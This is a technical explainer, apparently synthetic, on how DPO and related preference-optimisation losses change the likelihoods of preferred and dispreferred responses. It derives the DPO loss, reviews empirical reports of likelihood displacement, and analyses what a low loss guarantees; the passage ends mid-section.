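# How Preference Optimisation Changes the Likelihood of Preferred and Dispreferred Responses

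## What do preference objectives train, and what is meant by a change in likelihood?

Preference optimisation is a way of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person (or, increasingly, another model) judged to be better. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

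In practice, this training often makes both the better and the worse answer less probable, even though we might expect the better one to become more probable. Whether both have to become less probable, and by how much they can, are questions about the probabilities of whole responses.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set it out, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

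$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}),\qquad \log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

Every factor in the product is at most one, so a long response has a tiny probability even when nothing about it is unusual. If the tokens of a 300-token answer have an average log-probability of −1 (a probability of about 0.37 per token), the answer's log-likelihood is −300 and its probability is about $10^{-130}$. The model may still produce answers of this kind every time someone asks the question, because there are a great many of them and each has a very small share of the total probability.

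The raw probability of a response is therefore a poor guide to whether it is typical for the model, and changes in that probability also need careful interpretation. A fall of 10 nats in log-probability divides the probability of that exact string by about 22,000, but spread evenly over 300 tokens, it makes each token only about 3 per cent less likely.

### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Preference optimisation usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model by maximum likelihood, minimising $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ on example responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the model $\pi$ that is trained on preferences normally starts identical to it. Each preference example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response.

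In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates both answers and people choose between them, but developers often use answers from other models. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 existing conversations whose final answers came from a large model they could not identify, and they built a reference policy by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers. Lambert reports that for both SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, the preferred responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the dispreferred ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Training responses can therefore range from typical to extremely improbable under the reference policy.

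To connect such choices with numbers, DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a scalar reward $r(x,y)$, and a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is one unit higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is two units higher wins 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because only the difference matters. The model also assumes that all the responses can be ranked consistently. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that this fails when preferences form a cycle, such as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

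RLHF needs one more ingredient, a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference. Write the log-ratio of a response as

$$\Delta(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

the change in its log-likelihood since the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages this quantity, and there are two versions, depending on which model supplies the responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta(y)],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[-\Delta(y)].$$

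The reverse KL, on the left, is large when the trained model often produces responses that the reference almost never would. The forward KL, on the right, is large when the trained model now almost never produces responses that the reference produces often. Both are zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

The RLHF objective rewards good responses and charges for drift, with the reverse KL as the measure and a coefficient $\beta$ as the price:

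$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Rafailov and colleagues get from here to a loss on pairs in four steps.

1. *Solve for the best policy.* Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\Delta(y)-r(x,y)/\beta]$. Define
$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
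The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum lies where the KL is zero, at $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is the reference, reweighted by exponentiated reward.

2. *Solve for the reward.* Write $\Delta^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response under the best policy $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms in step 1 and rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\Delta^*(y)+\log Z(x)\big]$. Any reward is thus $\beta$ times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone.

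3. *Cancel the normaliser.* Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both. It drops out, which is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response.

4. *Fit by maximum likelihood.* Put the trainable $\pi$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the probability of the choices that the judges made. With $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the log-ratios of the two responses and $M=\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ for the margin between them, the loss on one pair is
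$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta M)=\log\big(1+e^{-\beta M}\big).$$

At the start of training the two models coincide, so $M=0$ and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. It falls as $M$ grows.

By the formula in step 1, the optimal policy has $\Delta(y)=r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so the normaliser that cancels in step 3 is the term that fixes the level of each response's log-likelihood. Cancelling it would lose no information if the data fixed the margin between every two possible responses, because those margins, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, would determine each probability. But a real dataset covers perhaps two responses per prompt out of an astronomical number. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that the constraints almost never suffice and the optimal policy is not unique.

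The equivalence with RLHF also describes the end point of training. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of it, in which the policy that globally minimises the pairwise loss is the optimal KL-penalised policy for a reward function that globally minimises the same loss. The theorem does not describe how the policy changes during gradient descent, and a neural network cannot in any case adjust the probability of each response separately.

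### The general margin loss

The argument also holds for losses other than the logistic one. Tang and colleagues treat the comparison as classifying which of the two responses won, and allow any convex function $f$ in the loss $f(\beta M)$, provided that $f$ slopes downwards at $M=0$, where training begins. It need not do so elsewhere. The common objectives differ mostly in how $f$ behaves when the margin is large.

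| Objective | Loss on one pair | Where the loss stops falling |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta M})$ | Nowhere |
| IPO | $\big(M-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | At $M=\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$; it rises beyond |
| SLiC, ranking part | $\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_w)+\log\pi(y_l)\big)$ | Once the log-likelihoods differ by $\delta$; it is flat beyond |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{T_w}\log\pi(y_w)-\tfrac{\beta}{T_l}\log\pi(y_l)-\gamma\big)$ | Nowhere |

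The table leaves out the prompt for brevity, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens.

**IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Azar, Rowland and colleagues. When the judges always agree about a pair, the logistic loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. IPO replaces it with a squared error around a finite target. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) stresses, this target is the same for every pair, however much the two responses differ in quality. Its value differs between papers. Tang and colleagues and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) write the loss as $(\beta M-1)^2$, which puts the target at $1/\beta$ (10 nats when $\beta=0.1$), while *Margin Adaptive DPO* puts it at $1/(2\beta)$ (5 nats for the same $\beta$).

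**SLiC** (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) uses a hinge loss. The version that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied to human preferences in *SLiC-HF* has no reference policy in the loss. This matters less than it seems, because the reference log-likelihoods are constant during training, so the raw gap $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ equals $M$ plus a fixed offset for each pair. Razin and colleagues use the same fact to cover all these losses together, by letting the function $f$ vary from pair to pair. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a later refinement that divides by the reference probabilities and so uses $M$ itself. The full SLiC-HF loss also has a cross-entropy term, which does not belong to the margin family because it directly rewards the likelihood of a single target response.

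Unlike the other objectives, **SimPO** is not a function of $M$ when the two responses differ in length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observe that longer sequences tend to have lower log-probabilities, and they score each response by its average log-probability per token. A nat gained by a 100-token response therefore counts for twice as much as a nat gained by a 200-token one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use a more general form that includes SimPO, in which each log-likelihood passes through its own function before the subtraction. SimPO's constant $\gamma$ is called a target margin, but it only shifts the logistic curve to the right and, unlike IPO's target, sets no ceiling.

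Convexity is convenient here but not required. The Savage loss $1/(1+e^{\beta M})^2$, one of the classification losses that Tang and colleagues tabulate, is not convex, since it falls from one to zero and flattens at both ends. It still fits the family in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which requires only quasi-convexity, meaning that the curve has a single valley or slopes one way throughout.

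### Which likelihood, and on which responses?

The preferred response's likelihood has fallen when its log-ratio is negative, $\Delta_w<0$. Razin and colleagues gave this phenomenon its usual name, *likelihood displacement*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the log-likelihood of the preferred responses, averaged over the dataset. They also apply the term to a single pair whose preferred response has lost probability. The average can fall even when the log-likelihoods of many individual preferred responses rise, and long responses can dominate it because they have more tokens over which to gain or lose log-likelihood.

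Suppose the reference policy gives $y_w$ a log-likelihood of −120 and $y_l$ one of −100, and training changes these to −126 and −116. Then $\Delta_w=-6$, $\Delta_l=-16$ and $M=10$. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, and the IPO loss with a target of 10 nats is zero. Training has gone well by either measure, even though the preferred response is now about 400 times less probable.

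With the same numbers, the dispreferred response is still 10 nats more probable than the preferred one. This wrong ranking is easy to confuse with displacement, but it is a separate problem. A positive margin means that the gap has moved towards the preferred response relative to the reference, which may have strongly favoured the dispreferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, for IPO, if the reference favours $y_l$ by more than the target margin, the ranking is still wrong when the loss is zero. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token on only about half of the *training* pairs.

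A reported "change in likelihood" can also refer to three different sets of responses:

- *The training pairs.* These are what the loss acts on and what the definition of displacement covers. Another model may have written them.
- *Held-out pairs.* Yuan and colleagues plot log-likelihoods on the evaluation split of a dataset of Reddit summaries. In one of their plots both curves trend upwards and in another both trend downwards, while the margin grows in each. Here a response can move only because training on other pairs moved it.
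- *The responses that the model generates.* Rafailov and colleagues tracked the reverse KL in their sentiment experiment, which is the average of $\Delta$ over the trained model's own output.

The answers need not agree in sign. The reverse KL is never negative, so the text a model now writes is on average *more* probable under it than under the reference, even if every response in the training set has lost probability. A falling curve on the training pairs therefore does not by itself show that the model's output has got worse. (Yuan and colleagues also use the letter Δ, but for the change over one gradient step, which is a different quantity from the total change since the reference.)

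When they introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues described its gradient as raising the likelihood of preferred responses and lowering that of dispreferred ones. Later descriptions are more cautious. Yuan and colleagues use the term "under-specification" because the objective specifies how the gap between the two responses should behave but not how either response should. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) makes the same criticism of SimPO, and Lambert lists under-specification among DPO's core issues. The loss depends on $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ only through their difference. What, if anything, does that imply for each of them?

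## How often do both likelihoods fall in practice?

Researchers have found that as the margin grows, both likelihoods can fall, both can rise, or the preferred response's likelihood can rise while the dispreferred response's falls. With plain DPO and responses of ordinary length, both fell in most recorded cases. It is harder to say how common this is across all training runs, because most published measurements come from researchers proposing a remedy, who had reason to pick settings where the fall was large.

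### The reports of 2024

According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues observed in *Smaug* (2024) that DPO lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. The effect is not limited to near-duplicates, since Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also saw the likelihood of preferred responses fall in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, where the answers in each pair were sampled separately.

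The experiment started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. The model wrote 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, making 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. During DPO training with $\beta=0.1$, the log-likelihood of the correct solutions fell while the margin kept growing, so the log-likelihood of the incorrect solutions must have fallen further. The log-likelihood of the correct solutions fell more when the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on those solutions.

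The model wrote most of the preferred solutions in this experiment, and human-written ones were added so that every problem had a correct solution. Unfamiliar text therefore cannot fully explain the fall. The model's accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6 to 61.8 per cent despite the fall.

Pang and colleagues also ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on only the correct solutions. This raised the likelihoods of both the correct and the incorrect solutions, and the two stayed close together.

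The *Smaug* observation and the GSM8K runs came from research experiments, but developers saw the same behaviour when training a model for release. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a model trained with several rounds of preference training, partly with DPO. Both likelihoods dropped consistently as the gap between them grew, even when the preferred responses were of high quality. The developers also worried about dispreferred responses that were still good, because DPO ignores the size of the difference in quality and keeps "unlearning" them.

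*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) gives figures for a multi-turn version of DPO, with and without an added NLL term. At step 200 of the third round of training, the smoothed log-likelihoods were:

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the NLL term | −166 | −350 | 184 |
| With the NLL term | −126 | −222 | 96 |

These are levels, not changes since the reference, so we can't tell from them how far the likelihoods had fallen in either run. They do show the effect of the loss. After the same number of steps, the run without the NLL term had log-likelihoods 40 nats lower for preferred responses and 128 nats lower for dispreferred ones. Adding the NLL term made the model perform worse, however, even though it kept both likelihoods higher. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues found that the same kind of term improved accuracy and made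 the preferred likelihood rise.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use the term "negative gradient" for updates that explicitly push down the likelihood of certain responses. DPO and IPO have one, while fine-tuning on preferred responses alone does not. The negative gradient is meant to lower the likelihood of dispreferred responses, but it is puzzling that the likelihood of preferred responses so often falls too. In their experiments, methods that had a negative gradient or trained on fresh samples from the model generally outperformed methods with neither. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, cite this work among the reports that both likelihoods often fall, and attribute to it an explanation based on limited model capacity.

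### One dataset, many losses

It is difficult to compare losses across these reports, because the models and the data differ as well. Yuan and colleagues held the data fixed. They trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries, a dataset called TL;DR, using one loss after another, and they repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B. They tracked the log-likelihoods on the evaluation split. With Mistral 7B, the overall trends were as follows:

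- DPO lowered both likelihoods, and the dispreferred one fell further. So did R-DPO, which adds a penalty for length to the margin.
- SimPO and IPO lowered both as well, measured as averages per token.
- SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), which sets a separate target for each response, raised the preferred likelihood and lowered the dispreferred one.
- CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), DPOP (the method from *Smaug*), RRHF (a ranking loss) and SLiC-HF all raised the preferred likelihood. Each of them explicitly rewards the likelihood of the preferred response or penalises its fall.

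Whether both likelihoods fell depended on whether the loss used only a margin or also acted on the preferred response by itself. The shape of the margin loss did not affect the direction. Both likelihoods fell under IPO, despite its finite target, as they did under DPO.

Azar and colleagues defined IPO on the log-likelihoods of whole responses, but the version in TRL, a widely used training library, divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Yuan and colleagues treat IPO as length-normalised for this reason, so their IPO result concerns a loss closer to SimPO than the original IPO formula is.

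Even when the likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses trended in opposite directions overall, they tended to rise and dip at the same training steps. A loss such as SPPO can therefore make the two likelihoods diverge over the long run without making their changes independent from one update to the next.

### Responses outside the training set

The likelihood of the training responses might fall because the model learns something specific to those strings. The fall would then matter less, since users will rarely ask for exactly those strings. The TL;DR curves are evidence against this explanation, and Yang and colleagues tested it on other datasets.

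One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data). Its datasets included UltraFeedback, in which several language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the preferred and dispreferred answers. Before DPO, both kinds of response in the test split clustered at high likelihoods. After training, that cluster was much smaller, and the average test-set log-likelihood had fallen for both preferred and dispreferred responses.

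They also report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, on held-out preferred responses in UltraFeedback. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after their own variant, which multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by 0.95. These perplexities correspond to negative log-likelihoods of 2.94 and 1.50 nats per token. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses was therefore about 1.4 nats per token lower under the DPO model, or nearly 290 nats lower over a 200-token answer. This compares two trained models, so it doesn't show how far DPO moved from the reference model.

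Mouiche and Bahi (2026) give the most detailed record of changes in likelihood relative to the reference model, in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They took four supervised fine-tuned models, trained each for five or six epochs, and measured the changes on held-out pairs. The table shows some of their results on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements of how helpful and harmless a chatbot's replies are. Cal-DPO is a version of DPO that also pulls each log-ratio towards its own fixed target.

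| Model | Loss | Change in preferred (nats) | Change in dispreferred (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | DPO | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | DPO | −0.06 | −0.88 |
| Pythia-410M | IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 |
| Pythia-410M | Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 |

All three DPO runs lowered both likelihoods, but by very different amounts. A change of −11.90 nats divides a response's probability by about 150,000, while a change of −0.06 nats reduces it by 6 per cent. Model size does not explain the difference. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size, but the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5-7B and 0.06 nats in LLaMA-7B.

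With IPO, the log-likelihood of preferred responses under Pythia-410M fell by less than a tenth as much as with DPO, although the margin still grew by 8.48 nats, compared with 14.45 for DPO. In this experiment, as on TL;DR, replacing DPO with IPO changed how far the log-likelihood moved but not its direction.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on UltraFeedback for one epoch and also found displacement with both DPO and SimPO. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters. The evidence for larger models comes mainly from the GSM8K runs with Llama 2 and the brief description in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*.

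### Runs in which likelihoods rise

Changing the dataset can turn a fall in the preferred response's likelihood into a rise, even when the model and the loss stay the same. When Mouiche and Bahi trained LLaMA-7B with DPO on UltraFeedback instead of Anthropic-HH, the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose by 1.13 nats on held-out pairs. For Pythia-410M, it fell by 7.33 nats on the same dataset. The direction depends on the combination of model and data, so a result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

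In the TL;DR run where both likelihoods rose, the rise was clearest towards the end of training. Yuan and colleagues point out that a joint rise can be worse than a joint fall when the dispreferred responses are unsafe, because the model becomes more likely to produce them even though the loss has dropped. A joint fall is more worrying when the developer wants the model to imitate the preferred responses, which may be human demonstrations or the output of a stronger model.

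Plain DPO can also raise the likelihood of the preferred response while lowering that of the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues observed this with GPT-2 small when each response was a single word.

### What the curves leave out

Nearly all of these results are averages over many pairs, and the choice of average can determine whether the likelihood appears to rise or fall. Suppose a dataset has two preferred responses. One has 50 tokens and gains 5 nats, or 0.1 nats per token. The other has 400 tokens and loses 20 nats, or 0.05 nats per token. The average change per response is −7.5 nats, so a plot of whole-response log-likelihoods shows displacement. The average of the two per-token changes is +0.025 nats, so a plot of per-token values shows a rise. Yuan and colleagues plot per-token averages for SimPO and IPO and whole-response values for the other losses, so the heights of the two groups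 of curves are not comparable.

*DPO-Shift* presents histograms of log-likelihoods before and after training, which show how the whole distribution shifted instead of reducing it to one number. They do not show which responses moved, or whether some became more likely while the average fell.

The loss of likelihood can also be very uneven within a single response. Im and colleagues examined the change in log-likelihood at each token after DPO. Most tokens changed by between −2.5 and +2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. A few outliers like these accounted for a large part of the displacement. For example, a 200-token response loses about 2 nats overall if one token loses 10 and each of the others gains 0.04. Im and colleagues suggest that this concentration explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while lowering the likelihood of the preferred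 responses.

The results also depend on when the likelihoods are measured. The Anthropic-HH figures come from five or six epochs of training, which give the likelihoods more time to move than the single epoch that Yang and colleagues and Im and colleagues used. The last point of a curve also may not describe the model that a developer keeps. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps, then chose the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that did best on held-out problems.

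Training in several rounds makes the total change even harder to see. In Pang and colleagues' scheme, each round's model generates the solutions for the next round and serves as its reference policy, so every log-ratio restarts from zero on a new set of responses. If a developer ran plain DPO this way and each of four rounds lowered the log-likelihood of its own preferred responses by 5 nats, no curve would show a fall of more than 5 nats. To find out what had happened to the first round's responses, the developer would have to score them again with the final model.

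## What does a lower loss guarantee about each response?

For a single pair, the DPO loss determines the margin exactly. The margin limits how much the preferred response's likelihood can have risen, but even a very low loss doesn't limit how much that likelihood can have fallen.

### From the loss to the margin

Suppose the DPO loss on a pair is at most $\varepsilon$, so that $\log(1+e^{-\beta M})\le\varepsilon$. Exponentiating, subtracting one and taking logarithms gives

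$$M\ \ge\ -\frac{\log(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}{\beta}.$$

At the starting loss of $\log 2$ the right-hand side is zero. Below that it grows slowly at first:

| Loss at most | Margin at least, β = 0.1 (nats) | Margin at least, β = 0.01 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 46.0 | 460 |

Training logs usually show an average loss over many pairs. The DPO loss is convex in $M$, so by Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average margin is at most the average loss. If the average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the same bound therefore holds for the average margin. For example, an average loss of 0.5 with $\beta=0.1$ guarantees an average margin of at least 4.3 nats.

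A few pairs with very large margins can account for most of that average, so the guarantee for individual pairs is much weaker. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests using Markov's inequality to relate a dataset's average loss to the margins of its pairs. The loss is never negative, and any pair with a margin of zero or less has a loss of at least $\log 2$. If the average loss is $\varepsilon$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\log 2$ of the pairs can have such a margin. An average loss of 0.5 guarantees a positive margin on only 28 per cent of pairs, and an average loss of 0.1 guarantees it on 86 per cent.

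Correcting a wrong ranking can require a much lower loss. If the reference favours $y_l$ by $c$ nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when $M\ge c$, which means a loss of at most $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. With $\beta=0.1$, correcting a reference error of 20 nats requires a loss of at most 0.127, and correcting an error of 50 nats requires at most 0.0067. The paper that presents this result also reports an experiment in which Pythia 2.8B was trained on Anthropic-HH. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly.

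### The same loss at different levels

Adding the same constant to $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ does not change $M$ or any loss that depends only on $M$. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this "likelihood underdetermination".

A prompt with only three possible responses is enough to show the effect. The reference policy gives probability 0.4 to the preferred response, 0.4 to the dispreferred one and 0.2 to a third response that appears in no training pair. The table compares two trained policies, with losses computed at $\beta=0.1$.

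| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third | $\Delta_w$ | $\Delta_l$ | $M$ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.41 | −0.69 | 1.10 | 0.640 |
| Policy B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | −1.90 | −3.00 | 1.10 | 0.640 |

Both policies make the preferred response three times as probable as the dispreferred one, so both have a margin of $\log 3$. Policy A does what the name "preference optimisation" suggests, but Policy B produces the third response 92 per cent of the time. Policy B's loss would be the same whether that response was nonsense or better than the other two.

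Both of these policies have the form $(3p,\ p,\ 1-4p)$ with $0<p<\tfrac14$. Every policy of this form has the same loss, but the probability of the preferred response can be anything strictly between 0 and 0.75.

Comparing the preferred response with the third one would separate A from B. The preferred response's margin over the third is +0.41 under A and −3.42 under B, so a loss on that pair would favour A if judges chose the preferred response. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that comparisons between every two possible responses would determine every probability, given a squared loss that matches differences in reward. No real dataset contains all these comparisons, so some modified objectives supply the missing constraint in other ways.

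Shift invariance allows the responses' probabilities to rise as easily as fall, so it does not explain why falls are more common. Guo and colleagues suggest that after supervised fine-tuning both responses are far more probable than meaningless text, so they are liable to lose probability through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. DPO then does little to restore it, because each pair's gradient is weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$, which shrinks as the margin $M$ grows. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight at a margin of 50 nats is about 1.3 per cent of its starting value. This explains why a fall might go uncorrected, but it does not show that forgetting causes the fall.

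### What the sum of probabilities adds

Because probabilities sum to one, the two log-ratios cannot shift upwards without limit. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the reference probabilities of the two responses. The trained model gives them probabilities $p_w e^{\Delta_w}$ and $p_l e^{\Delta_w-M}$, which together cannot exceed one:

$$p_w e^{\Delta_w}+p_l e^{\Delta_w-M}\le 1
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\Delta_w\le-\log\big(p_w+p_l e^{-M}\big)\le-\log p_w.$$

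The last expression is the simplest ceiling: a response cannot rise above probability one. Subtracting $M$ from the tighter ceiling gives a bound for the dispreferred response,

$$\Delta_l\le-\log\big(p_w e^{M}+p_l\big).$$

This bound is negative, and so the dispreferred response must have lost probability, once

$$M>\log\frac{1-p_l}{p_w}.$$

In the three-response example, the margin of 1.10 exceeds the threshold of $\log 1.5\approx0.41$, so every policy with that margin gives the dispreferred response a lower probability than the reference does. Below the threshold, the probabilities of both responses can rise. For example, the policy (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) has a margin of 0.22 and a lower DPO loss than the reference, but it makes the dispreferred response more probable.

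With only two possible responses, $1-p_l$ equals $p_w$ and the threshold is zero. Any positive margin then means that the dispreferred response's probability has fallen and the preferred response's has risen by the same amount, so displacement is impossible. This does not hold if there is a third response, even one with a tiny starting probability, because it can absorb the probability that the other two lose.

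The threshold is very high for text of ordinary length. If a preferred response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, and the dispreferred response has negligible probability, the threshold is about $100\log 2\approx69$ nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on the pair would have to drop below 0.001 before it implied anything about the sign of $\Delta_l$. For the 300-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the threshold is about 300 nats and the corresponding loss is around $10^{-13}$.

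By comparison, the average margin for Pythia-410M after DPO on Anthropic-HH was 14.45 nats. Dispreferred responses lost probability in that run and in most of the others, but the loss could have reached the same value without this, so the explanation must involve how gradient descent changes the model.

No similar argument gives a lower bound on $\Delta_w$. For any margin $M$ and any small $\delta > 0$, a model can assign probability $\delta$ to the preferred response and $\delta\,(p_l/p_w)\,e^{-M}$ to the dispreferred one, with the rest spread over other responses. The margin is then exactly $M$, while $\Delta_w=\log(\delta/p_w)$ can be made arbitrarily negative by shrinking $\delta$. The DPO loss can therefore be extremely low even when the model will almost never produce the preferred response.

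### Where each loss has its minimum

Training for longer does not remove the ambiguity. If every label for a pair favours the same response, no finite margin minimises the logistic loss.

Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that a single recorded choice is mistaken for a certain preference, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The policy then overfits, however strong the KL penalty is.

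When judges disagree in known proportions, the optimum is finite. If a share $\alpha$ of them prefers $y_w$, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives an optimal probability ratio that corresponds to

$$M=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 80 per cent agreement among the judges and $\beta=0.1$, the average loss is lowest when training has raised the log-probability of the majority's preferred response, relative to the other response, by 13.9 nats. That lowest loss is 0.50. A loss of 0.50 can therefore mean that training has finished on a dataset with this much disagreement, or that it has barely begun on one where the judges are unanimous.

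Since IPO has a finite target even for unanimous labels, a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ implies

$$\Big|M-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big|\le\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

and Jensen's inequality again extends the bound to averages. Unlike the DPO bound, this one has two sides, so a low IPO loss also limits how far the dispreferred response can fall *relative to the preferred one*. It leaves the common level free. With a target of 10 nats, the changes (+3, −7) and (−50, −60) both give zero loss.

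*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the reference policy can produce only two of three responses. Minimising the IPO loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but not their total, so any remaining probability can go to the third. The reverse KL is infinite when a policy produces something that the reference never would, so a policy can minimise the IPO loss and still score minus infinity on the RLHF objective. In practice the KL is finite because a language model normally gives every string some positive probability, but the ratio still does not determine how probable each response is.

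When responses appear in several pairs, IPO may not reach its target margins either. Fisch and colleagues consider three responses that are equally likely under the reference, with $y_2$ preferred to $y_1$ and $y_3$ preferred to $y_2$. If the target margin is 10 nats, IPO separates $y_3$ from $y_1$ by 20 nats. Adding a third pair, in which $y_3$ is preferred to $y_1$, reduces this separation to 13.3 nats even though the new pair also favours $y_3$, because IPO now targets a margin of 10 nats for all three pairs and they cannot all have it.

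### DPO minimisers outside the training data

Fisch and colleagues also characterise every policy that minimises the DPO loss in a simplified setting. They drop the prompt and assume that no response appears in more than one pair. They give each response its own parameter, so one response's score can change without directly changing another's.

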